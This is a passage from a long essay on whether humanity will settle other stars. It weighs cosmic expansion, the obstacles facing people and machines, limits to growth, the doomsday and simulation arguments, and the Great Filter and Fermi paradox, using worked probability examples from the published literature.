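The expansion of the universe is slowly putting other galaxies out of reach. The space between groups of galaxies is stretching at an accelerating rate, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach the most distant ones. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts the limit of that light's reach at 16.5 billion light years. The region within this limit holds about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those we can observe. Most of the galaxies in images like the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025).

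Ships can't travel as far as light can. A ship that leaves at half the speed of light and then coasts also loses speed as space expands. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, it gets only about a quarter as far as light would, so it can reach about 1.5 per cent of the volume that light can.

Ord calculates that about three galaxies move out of our reach each year, or one in five billion of those we could still reach. Waiting a million years would put about 0.02 per cent of them out of reach, and waiting a billion years about 20 per cent. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would still be reachable, because gravity holds them together. These figures assume the standard model of cosmology, in which expansion keeps accelerating, and Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on that model.

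There is therefore little reason to hurry. Ord points out that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of success by more than one part in five billion. A civilisation that decides not to leave this century has hundreds of millions of years to reconsider, if it survives.

### People and machines

In their 1992 book *Is Anyone Out There?*, the astronomer Frank Drake and the writer Dava Sobel argued that interstellar travel may remain impractical, or even impossible, for biological beings like us. In *A City on Mars* (2023), the biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith describe serious obstacles to settling even our own solar system. Martian soil is toxic, and radiation would threaten settlers' health. Nobody knows whether people can safely have children in low gravity, and nobody has built a sealed ecosystem that can support a large community for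 years.

Machines avoid many of these problems because they don't need air, food or children, and they can switch themselves off during the journey. But dust and radiation damage machines too, and a probe still needs energy, a way to slow down and a way to repair itself. To copy itself, it would also have to reproduce a whole industrial chain, from mining to electronics. The Weinersmiths' worries about law and conflict in space apply at least as strongly to machines, since governments might fear self-copying probes more than they fear a few colonists.

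Armstrong and Sandberg accept that a ship full of couples, with life support and a factory, would also count as a self-copying probe. It would weigh thousands of tonnes and have "a whole host of social problems". They also suggest that people could travel as data. In theory, one gram of diamond could record all the world's data and the brain connections of everyone in Britain. Travelling this way would work only if a computer could run a human mind from such a record.

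The answer therefore depends on whether machine successors count as settlers. The definition of a large cosmic future includes them, but a reader who counts only biological humans should give factor B a much lower probability.

The longer a civilisation survives, the more likely it is to learn how to settle other stars, if settlement is possible. If, for example, each century brings a 1 per cent chance of working out how to do it, the chance of having succeeded is 63 per cent after 10,000 years and more than 99.99 per cent after 100,000. For a civilisation that lasts that long and keeps trying, most of the remaining doubt is about whether settlement is possible.

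Settling other stars may not be possible. Armstrong and Sandberg consider whether there is some basic limit on what machines can automate, how fast large objects can travel, or how long equipment can keep working, but they know of no theoretical reason for one. They also distinguish showing that a design obeys known physics, which is fairly easy, from predicting when or whether anyone will build it.

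### Can growth continue?

Several arguments that a capable civilisation might stay small come from work on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any aliens. In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) argue that exponential growth may be unsustainable for any intelligent species. Human populations that grow exponentially often use up their resources, then slow down or collapse. Others, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari, grow slowly and are no less intelligent.

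Exponential growth has to stop. A civilisation that had filled the Solar System and needed 1 per cent more room each year would need about 440 million star systems after 2,000 years. By then, ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would have gone at most 200 light years, and only about 100,000 stars lie within that distance. The settlers would have to slow their growth, but they wouldn't have to stop spreading.

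Haqq-Misra and Baum themselves say that a slow-growing civilisation could still colonise space. They use slow growth to explain why aliens might not have arrived yet, but it matters less for humanity's prospects. If the number of settled systems doubled only once every million years, people would still fill the Milky Way in about 38 million years.

Collapse is the more serious possibility. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) is sympathetic to the argument and cites the rapid growth of the world economy since the 1950s as a sign that our present path is unsustainable. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) objects that the argument treats an interstellar civilisation as a single unit. Early humans spread because the number of tribes grew, whether or not each tribe lived sustainably, and colonies could multiply the same way.

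*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) adds that selection seems to favour groups that expand, since fast-growing societies took over most of the Earth and the San did not. It concedes that expansion between stars may differ too much from expansion on a planet for this comparison to hold. Neither reply applies to a civilisation that collapses before launching its first ship.

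### Burnout or a steady state

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, propose that every technological civilisation eventually either collapses or gives up unlimited growth. They start from a model of how cities grow:

growth in population = a × N^β − b × N

N is the population, and a and b depend on how many resources people have and need. In studies of modern cities, some measures of output rise faster than population, with β at about 1.2. When β is above 1, the equation predicts an infinite population within a finite time. This is impossible, so a city must either run out of resources or innovate in a way that restarts the process. The time until the next crisis is roughly proportional to 1/N^(β − 1), so larger populations need to innovate more often.

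Wong and Bartlett suggest that the internet is turning the world into one giant city. Crises would then come faster and faster until a solution arrived too late, an outcome they call burnout. A civilisation that understood the danger might choose stability and well-being over growth, and so lose interest in expanding across space.

Population growth alone would shorten the time between crises only slowly. With β at 1.2, the population has to grow 32-fold to halve that time, far more than the United Nations projects for this century. Wong and Bartlett speculate that β could rise as machines increasingly interact with each other. If β passed 2, the intervals would shrink so quickly that their sum would be finite, so the collapse would have a latest possible date.

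Wong and Bartlett say that the only evidence for their hypothesis so far is its basis in patterns seen in life on Earth. It requires the city equation to be correct and to apply both to the whole planet and to any civilisation. Their main example of a society that chose another goal is Bhutan, whose government pursues "Gross National Happiness", but they admit that Bhutan may be a special case.

Even if they are right, neither outcome would rule out later settlement. The survivors of a burnout could rebuild and try again. A society devoted to stability would have a reason to leave before Earth became uninhabitable, and it could found new settlements while keeping the population of each one steady.

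### Could settlement stall?

People might also settle a few stars and then stop. In 1998 the NASA scientist Geoffrey Landis modelled this with percolation theory, the mathematics of how a fluid seeps through a porous material. Each colony in his model either settles all the suitable stars around it or settles none.

Whether settlement spreads depends on the share of colonies willing to expand. In the model in *Quantifying the Fermi paradox in the local Solar neighborhood* (2014), every cluster of colonies eventually stops growing if that share is below about 31 per cent. A cluster can spread without limit if the share is higher, although it may leave gaps. The 31 per cent figure assumes that the stars form a cubic grid, in which each has six neighbours.

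If only 10 per cent of colonies are willing to found others, and Earth settles its six neighbours, the cluster will contain at most about 12 colonies on average. If those colonies lasted for millions of years, they would arguably be a small version of the large cosmic future, so expansion could stall without failing completely.

The result also depends heavily on unwilling colonies staying unwilling. *Quantifying the Fermi paradox in the local Solar neighborhood* mentions two simple changes that could overturn it: unwilling colonies might become willing, and neighbours might resettle colonies that die out. For example, if 20 per cent of colonies expand at once and each of the others has a 1 per cent chance of starting in each thousand years, the share that has expanded passes the threshold after about 15,000 years.

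A later model by Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues also allows for the motion of the stars. *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox* (2020) reports that settled clusters and nearly empty regions can exist side by side in this model. An empty region around Earth would help explain why we haven't met anyone, but it wouldn't stop our descendants from settling a cluster of their own.

### Is one willing group enough?

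A common reply to all these arguments is that only one group has to leave, even if most people stay at home. Armstrong and Sandberg list several that might want to go, including space enthusiasts, some religious groups, utilitarians who want to spread value across the universe, and people fleeing oppression or the law. If 1,000 groups each had an independent 1 per cent chance of founding a lasting interstellar settlement, the chance of them all failing would be about 1 in 23,000.

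But the groups may not be independent, because a single authority that controlled the Solar System could stop all of them at once. If there is a 30 per cent chance that such an authority will arise and enforce a permanent ban, the chance that no one settles another star is at least 30 per cent, no matter how many groups want to leave. The ban would be easiest to enforce early, while everyone lived around one star and only a few sites could launch a starship.

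Armstrong and Sandberg argue that even an authority opposed to settlement might expand. To stop anyone from escaping, it could send "police probes" to other stars and galaxies first. In an Oxford press release that SciTechDaily republished, Armstrong called such pre-emption "perhaps the best reason for expansion". An authority that could inspect every launch site would have less need to do this. If it sent out only police probes and confined everyone to the Solar System, the result would hardly count as a civilisation that had spread to many stars.

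The ban would also have to last. Like a constant risk of catastrophe, the risk of a lapse accumulates, so a ban with even a 0.1 per cent chance of lapsing each century would almost certainly end within a million years. AI systems might enforce a ban more reliably than any human government has. A reader's estimate for factor C should therefore depend more on whether anyone could prevent all settlement for millions of years than on how many people want to settle space.

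### What forecasters expect by 2100

Metaculus has a forecast for settlement within the Solar System. In November 2025, its question *Will humans have a sustainable off-world presence by 2100?* (Pshyeah, 2018) stood at 40 per cent, with 626 forecasters. The forecast had been 58 per cent in October 2024, with 537 forecasters, and 55 per cent the following month.

In late 2025, the site's forecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance that humanity would keep a continuous presence off Earth until 2050, but only a 0.1 per cent chance of a sustained settlement on the Moon before 2030. On a much smaller question, Metaculus' *In what year will the first private citizen become a permanent off-Earth resident?* (2025), the estimate from 30 people was January 2068.

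These forecasts are weak evidence about whether humanity will settle other stars. A settlement on Mars would show that people can live away from Earth, but the nearest star is about 100,000 times farther away than Mars at its most distant. The 2100 question is also about humans, whereas machines might make the first interstellar journeys. And a civilisation that has no settlements in 2100 may still have millions of years to build them. A forecaster who lowered their 2100 estimate from 58 to 40 per cent would have little reason to cut the chance of humanity ever settling other stars by a similar amount.

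## Does our early place in human history make a short future likely?

If humanity settles other worlds, almost everyone who ever lives will live after us. Newberry puts the total for a settled Solar System at 10²⁷ lives, which would make the 100 billion people born so far the first ten-quadrillionth of all humans. According to the doomsday argument, which uses no information about weapons, diseases or starships, it would be so surprising to find ourselves this early that humanity will probably end before the number of people ever born grows much larger.

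The physicist Brandon Carter thought of the doomsday argument first but didn't publish it. Leslie, whose estimate of extinction risk appears above, published it in 1989.

### The argument step by step

The argument has four premises:

- Before considering your own place in history, you give some probability to each possible total number of humans.
- You know your birth rank, which is your position in the order of all human births. It is about 100 billion.
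- You should reason as if you were randomly drawn from all observers who actually exist in your reference class. This is the self-sampling assumption (SSA).
- Your reference class contains every human who ever lives, including those in the future.

The last two premises make every birth rank equally likely. If N people ever live, the chance that you have rank r is:

P(r | N) = 1/N if N is at least r, and 0 otherwise

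Suppose the total number of humans ever born will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and you think both equally likely. Your chance of having your particular birth rank is 1 in 200 billion in the first case and 1 in 200 trillion in the second. Your rank therefore favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1, which raises its probability from 50 per cent to 99.9 per cent. If the smaller total is right, the remaining 100 billion people would be born within about 760 years at the present rate of about 132 million births a year.

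The result depends on the starting odds. In *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom starts with a 5 per cent chance of the short future and ends with about 98 per cent. Someone who started at 1 in 1,000 would end at even odds. But if the alternative to 200 billion people is 10²⁷, the odds shift towards the short future by a factor of 5 quadrillion, and hardly anyone starts out confident enough in a large future to still expect one after that.

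Bostrom compares the argument to drawing a ball from an urn. One urn contains ten numbered balls and another contains a million. If you pick an urn at random and draw ball number 7, you should be 99.999 per cent sure that you picked the small one. That inference is uncontroversial, but there is disagreement about whether being a particular person is like being a ball that someone drew.

The argument limits how many people will ever live, but not how long humanity will last. If people lived for thousands of years and had few children, 100 billion more births could take a very long time. Machines that weren't observers wouldn't add to the total, even if they filled the galaxy. The argument therefore counts only against large cosmic futures that contain a very large number of observers.

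Accepting the doomsday argument has some strange consequences. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, discusses an example based on Bostrom's work. Astronomers learn that a nearby star has a 90 per cent chance of exploding, which would do great damage on Earth but leave survivors. People then commit to settling space if the star explodes and staying at home if it doesn't. If settlement would multiply the total number of humans by 1,000, the doomsday argument implies that the chance of the explosion falls from 90 per cent to about 0.9 per cent, even if the star has already exploded and its light is still on the way. Olum calls it ridiculous that a plan could have such power and takes this as a sign that the argument is wrong.

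### Gott's version

Gott reached a similar conclusion without comparing hypotheses. His paper *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993) assumes only that you are a random intelligent observer, so the present is a random moment in humanity's existence. There is then a 95 per cent chance that the present falls within the middle 95 per cent of that existence. If only 2.5 per cent has passed, the future will be 39 times as long as the past. If 97.5 per cent has passed, it will be 1/39 as long. Therefore, with 95 per cent confidence:

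past / 39 < future < 39 × past

With a past of about 200,000 years, this gives the range mentioned earlier, from 5,100 to 7.8 million years.

The method seems to have worked elsewhere. Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and gave it an even chance of lasting between 2.7 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. In 1993 he made predictions for 44 New York stage shows, and all 37 that had closed by 2001 had done so within his limits, according to Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?*

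Leslie's argument shifts whatever probabilities a person starts with, so an optimist can remain fairly optimistic, but Gott's rule gives everyone the same answer, whatever else they know. Bostrom considers this the rule's main flaw. Someone who plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight shouldn't expect it to last many more years just because it has already stood for thousands. Gott defended applying the rule to humanity by arguing that "we have no actuarial data on other intelligent species". But people have other relevant evidence, such as how often asteroids strike and how many nuclear weapons exist.

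Gott later added a starting assumption, which is that the total duration is as likely to fall in any tenfold range as in any other. Combining this with SSA gives a simple formula:

chance that the total duration exceeds T = past / T

This reproduces Gott's interval, so his method amounts to the Bayesian argument with one particular prior. Olum finds that prior unreasonable for humanity because it isn't split between short and very long futures. He thinks we may well destroy ourselves fairly soon, but if we don't, we are likely to settle the galaxy and last for a very long time.

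Olum also offers an explanation for Gott's successes. Gott's prior gives too much weight to long durations, but Gott also ignores the fact that something long-lasting is more likely to be around when an observer arrives. These errors partly cancel. Olum checked this against Broadway shows that opened between 1970 and 1990, and found that the errors roughly cancelled for shows that ran for months or longer. For new shows they didn't. Gott's rule gives a show that has been open for four days a 97.5 per cent chance of closing within 156 days, but the records put the chance at 78 per cent. (Olum's text says 44 days, but his calculation uses four.)

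The answer also depends on whether one counts years or births. When Gott counted births, he expected between 1.8 billion and 2.7 trillion more people. At the current birth rate, humanity would reach the upper limit in about 19,000 years, compared with the upper limit of 7.8 million years he got by counting years. He put the chance that humanity will colonise the galaxy at about one in a billion, because colonisation would mean at least a billion times more people in the future than in the past.

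### Does existing at all favour a long future?

Olum's reply to the doomsday argument is that a larger humanity gives you more chances to exist. The self-indication assumption (SIA) holds that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers like you exist, in proportion to their number. In the worked example, this exactly cancels the effect of your birth rank:

| Step | Weight for 200 billion people | Weight for 200 trillion people |
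|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 1 | 1 |
| You exist (SIA) | × 1 | × 1,000 |
| Your rank is 100 billion | × 1,000 | × 1 |
| Final odds | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The odds are even again because SIA only returns you to the probability you had before considering your place in history. It doesn't make a long future likely.

Olum illustrates the choice between SSA and SIA with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. SSA makes heads 99 per cent likely, whereas SIA makes it 50 per cent likely.

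Each answer is correct for a different experiment. If a researcher picks people at random from a large pool, she is a hundred times more likely to pick you if the coin lands tails, so SIA's answer is right. If she has promised to include you however the coin lands, SSA's answer is right. Olum objects that she couldn't make that promise to everyone, since most of the people included on tails would have been left out on heads. A defender of SSA can reply that people don't exist before they are born, so there is no pool to pick them from.

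SIA also has a consequence that is hard to accept. Bostrom imagines two cosmological theories that fit the evidence equally well, one of which predicts a trillion times more observers than the other. Physicists want to run an experiment to decide between them. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because under SIA the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. SIA could favour a theory with enough observers despite any amount of contrary evidence. It also favours universes with many alien civilisations, which affects how to interpret the fact that we see none.

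Olum is inclined to agree with the philosopher, but also suggests that theories might deserve a lower prior in proportion to the size of the universe they predict. This penalty would remove the presumption, but if it also applied to predictions of a large human future, the doomsday argument would return at full strength. Anyone who adopts the penalty only for large universes has to explain why it shouldn't also apply to large human futures.

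Some critics reject both the doomsday argument and this reply. *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković's response to Olum, argues that his defence of SIA fails but that nobody has to accept the doomsday argument as a result. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* also finds the main arguments for SIA flawed or inconclusive.

### Who belongs in the reference class?

Applying SSA requires deciding who belongs in your reference class. In Olum's version of the coin toss, God creates ten humans on heads, and ten humans and 990 chimpanzees on tails. You are a human in one of the first ten rooms. The probability of heads is 99 per cent if chimpanzees belong in your reference class and 50 per cent if they don't. Your estimate of how the coin landed would therefore depend on how well chimpanzees can reason, even though you already know that you aren't one.

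The same problem arises with our ancestors and descendants. If Gott had started from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago, his range would have been about 51,000 to 78 million years. Future people who merge with machines might not count as human, so the class could end within the predicted range without any disaster.

In *Apocalypse Now?* (2016), the cosmologist Fergus Simpson thinks this problem is harmless. He illustrates this by ranking people by how far north they were born. The number of people born south of you in your town, country or continent is a reasonable guide to the number born north of you in the same area. These estimates differ because they are about different groups. It would be a mistake, though, to choose a boundary because it lies close to you. For instance, we shouldn't expect an imminent end just because few people have been born since the invention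 of nuclear weapons.

Simpson's reply shows that different classes can coexist, but someone can still choose a class that makes the argument fail. If the class contains only people who live before humanity settles space, and both futures contain the same number of them, your rank is equally likely in both. This choice needs a justification besides the comfort it brings. If people could always exclude observers whose situation differed from their own, they would also learn nothing from a low room number in God's coin toss, even if they accepted SSA.

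### Does the prior already include the date?

The philosopher Dennis Dieks accepts the mathematics but thinks the argument starts from the wrong probabilities. In *The Probability of Doom* (2001), he calls the argument "formally valid, but ineffective" because it relates two sets of probabilities without establishing the value of either.

People who estimate the chance of nuclear war already know roughly what year it is and what weapons exist. Dieks (2005), in *Reasoning About the Future*, argues that their estimates therefore already reflect our place in history, and that adjusting them for our birth rank would count the same information twice. On his account, someone who forgot the date should think a long history much more likely, then return to their ordinary estimate when told the date.

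He compares this with the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers toss a coin and wake Beauty on Monday if it lands heads, or on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails, using a drug to erase her memory of the first waking. "Thirders" think she should give heads a probability of one third when she wakes, and raise it to a half when she learns that it is Monday. "Halfers" think she should start at a half, so learning that it is Monday raises heads to two thirds. If heads stands for a short human history, tails for a long one, and learning that it is Monday for learning that we are early, then halfers raise the probability of a short history above the coin's odds, which is the doomsday shift, while thirders only return to those odds.

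Dieks's reply therefore commits him to the thirder answer. In the worked example, someone who had forgotten the date would have to favour the long future by 1,000 to 1. Dieks reaches this conclusion without assuming SIA, but anyone who finds SIA presumptuous may find the conclusion just as hard to accept.

Two other papers conclude that birth rank is very weak evidence of how many people will ever live. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) includes the rank in the description of the person whose existence counts as evidence. A person with rank 100 billion can exist only if at least 100 billion people ever live. This rules out smaller totals but doesn't change how likely 200 billion is relative to 200 trillion. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* finds that the rank rules out smaller totals but otherwise leaves the prior unchanged.

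Simpson objects to using a person's exact details as evidence about how many people exist. If you learn only that a certain set of six numbers once came up in a lottery, you can't conclude that there have been many draws, because someone picked those numbers after seeing the result. The match would be evidence of many draws only if someone had specified the numbers in advance. The objection therefore depends on whether anything specifies you in advance, which is also how Olum's two experiments differ.

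In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom estimates that he has encountered more than a hundred objections to the argument, many of which contradict one another. He also thinks the argument fails, but not for most of the reasons people give. A reader who can't decide whether it is sound could split their credence between the two possibilities. Someone who gave a crowded cosmic future a 30 per cent chance before considering the argument, and who thinks the argument is 50 per cent likely to be sound, would end up at about 15 per cent.

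### What if there are many civilisations?

Simpson claims that the doomsday argument survives SIA once it allows for other civilisations. He treats each civilisation as an urn of numbered balls, pours all the balls together and draws one. If the sizes of civilisations follow a power law, with many small ones and a few very large ones, the result is:

chance that humanity's total exceeds N = number of people so far / N

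This is Gott's formula applied to births. At 140 million births a year, the formula gives humanity an even chance of lasting about another 700 years. Simpson finds a 13 per cent chance that humanity ends before 2100, which he approximates as 0.2 per cent a year.

This is close to the 0.18 per cent a year implied by Ord's estimate, but the agreement means little. Simpson's figure depends almost entirely on how many people have lived and how many are born each year, so it would be much the same if nobody had invented nuclear weapons. It also applies only to the near future, because the risk in his formula falls as the number of past births grows. Even so, the formula gives humanity only a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of reaching 10²⁷ lives.

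Simpson avoids the effect of SIA by assuming that the total number of observers in the universe does not depend on how large civilisations become. If civilisations are larger, there must then be fewer of them, so the total stays the same and SIA gives no extra weight to large civilisations. But the number of civilisations may depend on how often planets produce intelligent life, which has little to do with how long that life lasts. In that case, larger civilisations would mean more observers, and SIA would cancel the shift towards a short future as before.

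Other researchers found that allowing for many civilisations makes the conclusion much milder. *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* introduced a "universal doomsday" argument, and Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013) calculated its strength in *Universal Doomsday*. They assume SSA with a reference class that includes observers in every civilisation. Being early is then evidence that long-lived civilisations are rare, because if they were common, most observers would live late in one. It gives no further evidence about which kind ours is, because short-lived and long-lived civilisations contain equally many early people.

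Let f be the share of civilisations that become long-lived, each with R times as many people as a short-lived one. The chance that a random observer is early is:

P(early | f) = 1 / (1 + f × (R − 1))

If every value of f seems equally likely at the start, the chance that our civilisation will be long-lived falls from 50 per cent to about 1/ln R. When R is a million, that is 7 per cent. The original doomsday argument would make it one in a million. If civilisations face several independent threats, and the share that survives each one is equally uncertain, the chance falls further. These are the results of Gerig and colleagues' formulas when R is a million:

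| Number of threats | Chance of a long future beforehand | After the original argument | After the universal argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 in 1 million | 7% |
| 2 | 25% | 1 in 3 million | 1% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 1 in 7 million | 0.2% |

The size of the possible future matters much less here, because the formula uses only the logarithm of R. With one threat and a future of 10²⁷ people instead of 200 billion, the chance is still 2.8 per cent.

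Other starting assumptions give far worse results. In two of Gerig and colleagues' examples, half of all civilisations survive each threat, but the number of threats is unknown. The paper's formulas give a starting chance of a long future of about 40 per cent in both examples, although the paper prints about 80. Taking our early place in history into account lowers that chance to about 2 per cent if very large numbers of threats are extremely unlikely, and to 4 in a million if they are only moderately unlikely.

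In *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds* (2012), Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin explain that our early place in human history should change our confidence in theories about how common long-lived civilisations are. Someone who already knew that 30 per cent of civilisations become long-lived could still give ours a 30 per cent chance. The self-indication assumption (SIA) would also remove the change in our confidence in those theories, but the three say they disagree with one another about whether to accept it.

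### Is the sky really there to settle?

Humanity could also miss a large cosmic future if we live in a computer simulation and the stars we see aren't real. In 2003 Bostrom argued that a civilisation with enormous computing power could run detailed simulations of earlier people, who couldn't tell that they were simulated. He concluded that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations end before they gain this ability, almost none of those that gain it run many such simulations, or we almost certainly live in a simulation.

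Center on Long-Term Risk's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016), an essay by Brian Tomasik, applies this to humanity's prospects. If people like us are equally likely to be any of the people in this situation, then:

chance that we live on a real Earth = real people / (real people + simulated people)

With one real Earth and three equally populated simulated ones, the chance of being on the real one is one in four. As rough inputs, Tomasik supposes that the far future could contain at least 10³⁰ times as much experience as Earth in the near term, and that a millionth of it might go to simulating planets that are about to settle space. Simulated people would then outnumber real ones by at least 10²⁴ to 1.

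Living in a simulation would make a short future more likely, because most simulations are probably short. A civilisation can run many brief ones with the computing power that one long one needs, and simulating a planet-sized computer would probably require a real computer at least as large. The simulated sky could be little more than a backdrop. The economist Robin Hanson argues that, if few simulations last through all of human history, our world is more likely to end soon. Greene considers the danger that the simulators might end our world if we began to run simulations ourselves.

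The conclusion requires that computers can produce conscious minds, that some civilisation builds enough of them, and that it chooses to simulate people like us in large numbers. The simulations must also usually end early. Tomasik thinks some could be long, but doubts that a civilisation would simulate a future as large as its own.

Tomasik's calculation uses SSA with a reference class of humans who think they live on Earth before anyone has settled space. Choosing a narrow class like this one avoids the doomsday argument's conclusion, but the simulation argument still applies.

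Much also depends on how confident one is that simulated people outnumber real ones. Harris reports in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that Bostrom has put the chance that we live in a simulation at about 20 per cent. If every simulation ended early, that 20 per cent would reduce a 50 per cent chance of a large future to 40 per cent. The chance would become negligible only if we were almost certain that we are simulated.

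The simulation argument also requires some civilisation to have survived long enough to build vast computers. If our simulators are descendants of a real humanity, that civilisation came from the original Earth and may already have spread to other stars. Humanity as a whole might then have a large future, even though the people in the simulation would miss it.

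## Does the empty night sky mean that civilisations like ours usually fail?

If the stars are real, it matters that nobody seems to live around them. Even slow ships could cross the Milky Way in about 100 million years, and the galaxy is roughly a hundred times older than that, so an earlier civilisation that wanted to settle all of it would have had plenty of time. Yet astronomers can explain what they see, from nearby stars to distant galaxies, without supposing that anyone has altered it.

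The night sky may be empty because civilisations like ours nearly always fail before they spread, which would be a very bad sign for humanity. It may instead be empty because hardly any other civilisations have ever existed, in which case it has little bearing on our prospects.

### The Great Filter

The Great Filter is whatever makes it improbable that lifeless matter gives rise to a civilisation visible across space. *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) divides the path into nine steps: a suitable star system, molecules that copy themselves, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present stage, and an explosive spread across space. Biologists and economists can tell a plausible story about each step. But we see no civilisation that has completed all nine, so at least one step must be much harder than it looks.

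The argument fits into one line:

N × p × q ≤ about 1

N is the number of planets in view on which the process could have started, p is the chance that such a planet reaches our stage, and q is the chance that a civilisation at our stage goes on to become visible. The expected number of visible civilisations is N × p × q. The chance of seeing none would be 37 per cent if that number were 1 and about 1 in 22,000 if it were 10, so the expected number is unlikely to be much above 1.

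Suppose there are 10¹⁰ (10 billion) such planets:

| Chance that a planet reaches our stage | Civilisations at our stage | Highest plausible chance of becoming visible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 | No limit |
| 1 in 10¹² | 0.01 | No limit |

In the first row, a danger that destroyed 99 per cent of civilisations would still leave 100,000 to spread, so a filter ahead of us would have to stop almost every civilisation to explain the empty sky. In the last row, we are probably alone, so the sky would look just as empty whether our own chance of spreading was 1 per cent or 99 per cent.

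Hanson concludes that the easier it was for life to reach our stage, the bleaker our future probably is. He therefore thinks finding evidence of aliens would be bad news, though worth knowing. In *Where are they*, Bostrom likewise distinguishes between a filter in our distant past and one in the coming decades or millennia.

How much the empty sky should worry a person depends on how easy they think the past was. Imagine a forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance that half of all civilisations at our stage become visible, and a 30 per cent chance that only one in a billion does. The forecaster also thinks that planets reach our stage either fairly easily (1 in 1,000) or hardly ever (1 in 10¹²), and treats the two questions as independent. An easy past and a bright future together would mean five million visible civilisations, so the empty sky rules out that combination. The other three remain:

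| Credence in an easy past | Chance of a bright future before looking at the sky | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 68% |
| 50% | 70% | 54% |
| 90% | 70% | 19% |
| 99% | 70% | 2% |

The empty sky is devastating only for someone who was already very confident that planets often produce civilisations.

### Why an empty galaxy need not be surprising

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that that confidence is unjustified. People usually estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way with the Drake equation. It multiplies the rate of star formation, the share of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each of those stars, the shares of these planets on which life, intelligence and detectable technology appear, and how long a civilisation stays detectable. Most people use a single best guess for each factor, so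 the result looks like a firm prediction even when some of the guesses could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

A toy example shows how much uncertainty about the factors matters. The chance of a civilisation at each star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the best guess of 0.1 for each gives a one-in-a-billion chance per star, or 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. If every factor were known to be 0.1, the chance of an empty galaxy would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if a computer draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time. The mean is still 100 civilisations, but the median is only about nine, because a few low draws make the whole product tiny.

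Sandberg and colleagues then did the same with real estimates, in two ways. First they randomly recombined the published guesses for each Drake factor. The median result was 100 civilisations in the galaxy and the mean was 53 million, but 30 per cent of the combinations gave less than one civilisation per galaxy, and 10 per cent gave so few that we would be alone in the observable universe.

For the second calculation they chose their own ranges. Most of the uncertainty came from the origin of life, since nobody knows how much suitable chemistry a young planet has or how often that chemistry produces something that can evolve. They set the median at one origin of life per habitable planet, which is optimistic, but allowed a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The chance that we are alone rose to 52 per cent for the galaxy and 38 per cent for the observable universe. Using the most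 optimistic published guess for every other factor only reduced these chances to 41 and 32 per cent.

These probabilities don't yet take the empty sky into account. Different observations raise them by different amounts:

| Observation | Alone in the Milky Way | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation at 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
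| No galaxy-wide civilisation in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No settlers have reached our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The observations lowered the median estimate of the share of planets with life by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but lowered the median estimate of how long a civilisation stays detectable by a factor of about two at most. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence mainly shows that life is rare, and is only very weak evidence that we will soon die out or never travel between the stars.

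These figures give a rough measure of how weak the evidence is. The last row implies that there was already about a 45 per cent chance (0.38 divided by 0.85) that no settlers would have arrived. If someone accepts these figures but starts with a 20 per cent chance that interstellar settlement is impossible for everyone, the absence of settlers raises that chance to about 36 per cent. That is a real increase, but far from proof that a barrier lies ahead.

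The conclusion depends on which factor is most uncertain. When a product turns out smaller than expected, we should mostly lower our estimate of the least certain factor. Sandberg and colleagues let their estimate for the origin of life vary by hundreds of orders of magnitude but assumed that at least one civilisation in a hundred becomes detectable. They acknowledge that the result could change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the past steps to less than seven orders of magnitude, or if the chance of becoming detectable proved to be radically uncertain too. Someone who suspects that a universal obstacle stops every civilisation already considers that chance radically uncertain.

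### Was our evolution a long series of lucky breaks?

Biologists may be able to narrow the uncertainty about the past. The main argument that our evolution was improbable comes from Brandon Carter, the physicist who first thought of the doomsday argument. Humans appeared about five billion years into the Sun's ten-billion-year life. Carter saw no reason why the time evolution needs to produce beings like us should be close to the lifetime of a star. If it usually needs much less time, we should have appeared earlier in Earth's history. If it usually needs far more, such beings never evolve on nearly every planet, and on the few where they do, they tend to appear late. He inferred that our evolution included at least one "hard step", which typically takes much longer than a planet stays habitable.

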